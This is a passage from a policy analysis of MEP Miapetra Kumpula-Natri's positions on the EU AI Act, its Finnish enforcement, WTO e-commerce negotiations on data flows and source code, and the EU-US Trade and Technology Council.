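As with the Data Act, Kumpula-Natri sometimes asked for looser rules. The Commission's proposal required training data to be free of errors, which is impossible for any large dataset. An amendment under her name asked for best efforts instead, and the final Act similarly requires data to be error-free "to the best extent possible". Another amendment would have required the people overseeing a system to understand it "sufficiently" rather than "fully".

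For S&D, she also proposed an EU programme of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The Commission would have run it with the member states. Small firms would have had a contact point for compliance questions and help with impact assessments. The final Act left sandboxes mainly to national authorities and required each country to have at least one. The quality of the advice therefore depended on national budgets, which became her main worry in Finland.

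### The speech of 13 June 2023

The day before Parliament adopted its negotiating position, Kumpula-Natri gave her only plenary speech on the AI Act. She said the Act would boost the use of AI while reflecting the principle that "societies are built on rules". She had just returned from Washington, where people had repeatedly told her that the United States lagged behind the EU. She expected the law to influence other countries.

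She opposed three uses in particular. The final Act restricts them all, to different degrees:

- **Predictive policing.** She did not want software to label people as probable criminals. The Act bans such predictions about individuals only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, so police can still use software to support an assessment based on facts linked to a crime.
- **Citizen scoring.** She welcomed a ban that would also cover private entities. The Commission had proposed to ban scoring only by or for public authorities, and the final ban applies to both.
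- **Emotion recognition.** She asked whether members wanted it in their children's schools or at work. The Act bans it in both places, except for medical or safety reasons.

Her speech did not mention facial recognition in public places, the main dispute of the debate. The EPP wanted exceptions for finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks. Petar Vitanov, speaking for S&D, said such amendments would make the agreed bans meaningless. The final Act lets police use real-time identification in several narrow situations, so S&D lost much of what it had defended there.

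She also did not mention extreme risks or a pause in AI development, although other speakers did. Alexandra Geese cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, noted that more than 1,000 experts and entrepreneurs had called for a moratorium. Thierry Breton rejected a pause, and Brando Benifei said that Parliament was responding to existing risks, not futuristic ones.

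None of the 113 amendments deals with extinction, a pause in AI development or AI escaping human control, and her 2025 speech in Helsinki does not mention them either. Her other speech, of about a minute, also leaves them out, but a speech that short is weak evidence of what she thinks about them. In the closest amendment, she, Gálvez Muñoz and others asked that people be able to oversee and control high-risk systems. The amendment was about accountability for decisions that affect people, and it would have added little protection against a system that actively resisted control.

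Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### Enforcing the Act in Finland

Each EU country has to decide who enforces the AI Act. The Finnish government's bill divided supervision among ten authorities, with the transport and communications agency, Traficom, as the central contact point. Each authority could impose fines of up to €100,000, and a joint board would decide on larger ones. The Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 50/2025 rd* (2025) records the first debate on the bill, on 14 May 2025.

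The government planned to pay for the first phase by moving existing funds. Jaana Strandman of the Finns Party, a governing party, told Parliament that the authorities expected to need about €2 million to set up supervision and about €5 million a year once it was fully running.

Kumpula-Natri said she was tired of arguing about whether to regulate AI, because good regulation could help development. She was more alarmed by a decision she had found online, in which the ministerial committee on economic policy said the government would not fund extra administrative work arising from EU law. She called this senseless. The AI Act requires authorities to advise small firms as well as police them. She argued that if nobody had time to answer questions or process notifications, firms would put off using AI, which would limit growth more than the regulation itself.

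Wille Rydman, the minister for economic affairs, was more worried about the regulation. He said China developed AI with little concern for ethical rules, while the United States let companies innovate and regulated later if problems appeared. He feared that the EU's own rules might shut it out of AI development. His party colleague Mikko Polvinen warned Finland not to build a heavier system of supervision than the Act required.

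Kumpula-Natri separated regulation from resources too sharply. Firms need official advice on the AI Act only because the Act exists, so waiting for that advice is partly a burden of regulation. But her argument was more useful for Parliament's decision, because Finland could not repeal the Act but could decide how long a small firm would wait for an answer. Rydman acknowledged the first constraint when he said that the bill did only what EU law required, and he partly conceded her point by saying that later phases might well need more money.

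She also asked the government to start work on using AI for public decisions in real time. This would require analysing constitutional law and officials' personal legal responsibility for their decisions, and she accepted that it would take longer than one government's term. She compared the present hesitation to when companies and associations held strategy meetings about whether to have a website. The comparison fits the spread of the technology but not the legal problem, since a website does not decide whether somebody receives a benefit. Rydman replied only that the state was already introducing AI and preparing further measures.

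### The AI part of the digital omnibus

Six months after that debate, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Standards for how companies should comply were late, and many countries had not appointed their authorities. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

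The Commission's proposal would have helped with some of Kumpula-Natri's concerns but undone some of her work. More time helps understaffed authorities if governments use it to hire. The proposal also included an EU-level sandbox, similar to one she had tabled for S&D in 2022. But it would have replaced companies' duty to make their staff AI-literate with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. The delay also means job applicants must wait another 16 months before the high-risk requirements apply to the software that ranks them.

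## What did she seek in transatlantic technology policy and digital trade?

Kumpula-Natri wanted data to cross borders freely as long as European legal protection went with it. She also wanted the EU and the United States to agree on technology standards that other countries would follow. She had less power here than on the data laws, because the Commission, not Parliament, negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

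### Her posts

The biography from Les Rencontres Économiques lists her as vice-chair of the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. She was also a vice-chair of the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, in which the delegation meets members of Congress. These posts gave her contacts and a reason to speak in debates, but a delegation cannot amend or adopt laws. As a substitute on the Committee on International Trade (INTA), she could speak and table amendments but could vote only in place of an absent full member.

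INTA also made her its standing rapporteur for the e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), to follow them on the committee's behalf for as long as they lasted. According to a speaker biography from Project Liberty, which held a summit on the future of the internet in Washington in 2024, she led the group that monitored the talks. The rapporteur post offered the most influence, because the EU cannot conclude a trade agreement without Parliament's consent. But Parliament can only accept or reject the finished text, so a rapporteur has to make clear early what Parliament would refuse.

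### Data localisation and European control

In *MEP*, Stolton (2020) interviewed her about the EU's data plans in November 2020, about a week before the Commission proposed the Data Governance Act. Much of the interview was about networks. EU countries had agreed to finish auctioning 5G frequencies by 2021, and she was frustrated that they had held only about 26 per cent of the auctions. She did not see how Europe could lead in industrial data if its factories lacked the connections to send it. She also stressed application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another automatically.

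Stolton then asked about criticism that the coming law was protectionist. Kumpula-Natri said she would wait for the text, but that requiring data to stay in a particular country or region (data localisation) was "not the first answer". She would use it only in very critical circumstances, partly for commercial reasons, because European companies also operate abroad and localisation could disrupt systems that already worked well.

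In the same interview she said that every company handling Europeans' data must follow EU rules, that sensitive data needed strong protection wherever it was processed, and that the EU had to deal with foreign laws that put such data at risk. She was wary of the term "data sovereignty" if it meant isolation. She preferred to give users control over their data and the right to know where it was.

These positions are compatible because data stored in one country can be subject to another country's laws. If a Finnish hospital stores its records in Frankfurt with an American cloud company, a US court may still be able to order the company to hand them over. Localisation would not solve that problem. Virginie Joron, a French member of the far-right ID group, cited the same American power in a 2021 debate to argue that Europe should favour its own cloud companies.

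Joron's conclusion is harder for Kumpula-Natri to answer than the case for localisation. If the risk comes from who owns the provider, the surest protection is to use a European one, but she did not want to shut out American providers. The Data Act later took a middle course by requiring cloud providers to protect non-personal data from unlawful access by foreign governments. That may not be enough when a provider must break either a European law or an American one.

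She said little specifically about transfers of personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for these transfers in July 2020, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance. In October 2021 her S&D colleague Juan Fernando López Aguilar told the plenary that a new agreement was urgent, but her speech in that debate did not mention it. The European Commission approved transfers again in July 2023, after the United States limited its surveillance by executive order and set up a court to review complaints. Her 2020 principle that data handled abroad should have as much legal protection as in the EU is close to the test the court applied.

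### The WTO negotiations on e-commerce

In *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, Burri (2023) called e-commerce one of the very few areas of trade law in which countries were willing to make new rules. They did so in a smaller group because the WTO as a whole decides by consensus. According to Grieger (2024) in *WTO agreement on electronic commerce*, Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks, whose 91 participants accounted for more than 90 per cent of world trade.

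The best evidence of what Kumpula-Natri wanted from the talks is her January 2024 amendment to a Parliament resolution on the WTO. The amendment appears in Parltrack's *2 Amendments of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2023/2868(RSP)* (2024), which prints the committee's draft and her changes as one continuous text, so the passage shows what she supported but not which words she added. The passage sets out positions on four issues.

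**Customs duties.** Since 1998, WTO members have agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. A country may tax a film on a disc at the border, but not the same film as a download. The ban is temporary, and members must keep renewing it. The amendment called for a "fair and permanent solution" and said that letting the ban lapse would especially hurt small firms and women. Some developing countries object that they lose more revenue as trade moves online, and that the companies that benefit are mostly foreign. According to the amendment, duty-free transmission also helps developing countries by making trade cheaper for them.

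A clause on data flows would stop a government from blocking transfers that a company needs for its business. But the GDPR itself restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weak protection, so another country could challenge it as a trade barrier unless the trade agreement made an exception for privacy law. The amendment supported free data flows on the condition that any agreement comply with EU legislation.

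A ban on data localisation would stop a country from making a Finnish company build a data centre there before serving local customers. This would have suited the view Kumpula-Natri expressed in 2020. The amendment again made compliance with EU law a condition, so the EU could still have required local storage in the critical cases she had allowed for.

Companies want protection from governments that demand their source code, the instructions programmers write, before they can enter a market. They fear that the code will end up with a local competitor. A typical digital trade clause therefore bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software.

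Such a clause can hinder an AI regulator. Suppose an American company sells hiring software in Finland, and the Finnish authority suspects that it gives women lower scores. If the authority still cannot tell whether the software complies with the law after testing it and reading the documentation, the AI Act lets it request the source code. If the company refuses, the authority can take the software off the market, which makes access to the code a condition of selling the software. The United States could argue that this breaks the trade agreement, and the EU would have to show that an exception applied.

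The wording of the exception is therefore crucial. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation or inspection. That would probably cover the Finnish case, but it might not cover a routine check of every high-risk system before sale. The agreement also protects algorithms expressed in source code. Regulators may learn little from a modern AI system's code alone, because its behaviour depends mostly on numerical values learned from data. A regulator would want those values too, but a company could argue that the clause protects the values as well.

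The amendment said that an agreement must comply with "existing as well as future EU legislation" on source code and leave enough room to regulate, but it did not propose an exception of its own. The word "future" mattered because Parliament did not approve the AI Act until two months later. But this was a very broad negotiating demand, and other countries would have had little reason to accept commitments that the EU could override with a later law.

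### What became of the agreement

The United States had already removed most of the problem in October 2023, when it withdrew its support for WTO rules on data flows, localisation and source code, saying it needed room for its own debates on regulation. The text that 82 members agreed on 26 July 2024 has no rules on any of the three. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the countries that join, with a review after five years. It also covers matters such as the recognition of electronic signatures and, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations*, open government data. The United States did not join even this narrower agreement, according to Digital Watch's *WTO faces crucial test amid Trump's tariff gambit*.

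The result was mixed for Kumpula-Natri. EU regulators kept their freedom to inspect software, but European companies gained no protection against the localisation rules she had warned about. The amendment had also called for a deal by the WTO's ministerial conference in February 2024, but the deal came five months later. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) called the outcome a modest success in *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*.

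The agreement still had to be added to WTO law. This requires every member's consent, so any member can block it, even one that took no part in the talks. In March 2026, industry groups were still asking the WTO to take this step (DIGITALEUROPE, *Delivering on digital trade at MC14*, 2026).

The older, WTO-wide ban on customs duties was also in doubt. It was due to expire at that month's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, or on 31 March, whichever came first. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Gear Up for E-Commerce Outcomes at MC14* reports that when members met in September 2025, most wanted to keep the ban but some did not. Kumpula-Natri had left the European Parliament by then, though her industry post again involves trade policy.

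### The Trade and Technology Council

In 2021 the EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which had no power to make law. Senior officials from both sides met every few months, and ten working groups covered subjects such as AI, technical standards and supply chains.

Kumpula-Natri spoke about the EU-US Trade and Technology Council a week after it first met in Pittsburgh. She said that if the two sides could agree on human-centred AI, common standards and markets for green technology, the result would be a "trans-Atlantic effect" that was better than the Brussels effect. Her speech is in the European Parliament's *Prihodnost odnosov med EU in ZDA* (2021). The idea also had support outside her political group. Five weeks later, the Spanish conservative Juan Ignacio Zoido Álvarez called for a "Brussels-Washington effect".

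She also wanted members of Parliament to oversee the new council. In October she supported a subcommittee on technology and trade within the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue. On 11 November she told the plenary that the committees involved had agreed to it, according to the European Parliament's *Relato integral dos debates* (2021). This was a modest institutional gain, and many others had asked for the same kind of oversight.

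Members also raised the main doubts about the TTC in that debate. Tiziana Beghin, an Italian independent, asked how committed the two sides could be if nothing they agreed was binding. Helmut Scholz of the Left group said many people feared that corporate interests would take over the council. He saw a return of the regulatory cooperation that had made an earlier EU–US trade negotiation unpopular, this time without a trade agreement. These worries are in tension, since a council too weak to bind anyone could also do little to weaken EU law. Dragoș Tudorache raised a more practical obstacle. He said the EU sets standards from the top down, while the Americans develop them with industry.

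In *How the Trade and Technology Council has laid the groundwork*, Kumpula-Natri (2022) acknowledged that the TTC was not a legislative body but valued it for helping the EU and US coordinate their response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She also thought regular contact between officials might reduce the uncertainty created by the coming US elections.

The TTC did make progress on common definitions when its experts published a shared list of 65 AI terms in May 2023. But definitions are much easier to agree on than the obligations of those who make AI systems. The TTC held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven on 4 and 5 April 2024, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Eunews (2024) reports that both sides were then to reflect on the council's future while they held elections. She had hoped that officials could carry the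 work through political change, but that depended on governments still wanting the council to meet.

### Washington and the Brussels effect

Kumpula-Natri spent a week in Washington in early June 2023. In her plenary speech on the AI Act the following week, she called herself "a strong believer of the Brussels effect" (European Parliament, 2023). She did not say whom she had met in Washington. People who agree to see a visiting European legislator may well be more interested in EU rules than most of Washington, so their remarks about the United States lagging behind are weak evidence of American opinion.

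In the same speech she said that an internationally aligned definition of AI would help the Act do good globally. The EU adopted that definition from the OECD. This probably made the Act easier for other countries to copy, but adopting an outside standard is closer to the transatlantic cooperation she had praised in 2021 than to the Brussels effect.

The GDPR influenced both companies and governments abroad. Many multinationals followed GDPR-style standards everywhere because that was more efficient than managing different rules in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

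The best evidence in her favour on AI is foreign legislation. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does for high-risk ones. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but later postponed it. News From The States reports that many American lawmakers concerned with consumer protection treat the AI Act as a model, while others see it as a warning. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and sets no fines.

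The effect on companies should vary with the product. Because large general-purpose models are so expensive to train, a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, and EU rules on training could shape the model that everyone uses. A maker of hiring software can more easily sell different versions, adding human oversight and notices to applicants for European customers and leaving them out elsewhere. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted early on that the Brussels effect would be limited, and *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) found it less apparent for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

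American politics has also gone against her expectation. The Brussels Times reports that Washington came to see the EU as a hostile regulator of American companies, which makes it politically risky for American politicians to copy EU rules openly. The EU has also weakened its own example by postponing the high-risk rules. Foreign companies that sell hiring software in the EU do not yet have to meet those requirements, so they have none to extend to their customers elsewhere.
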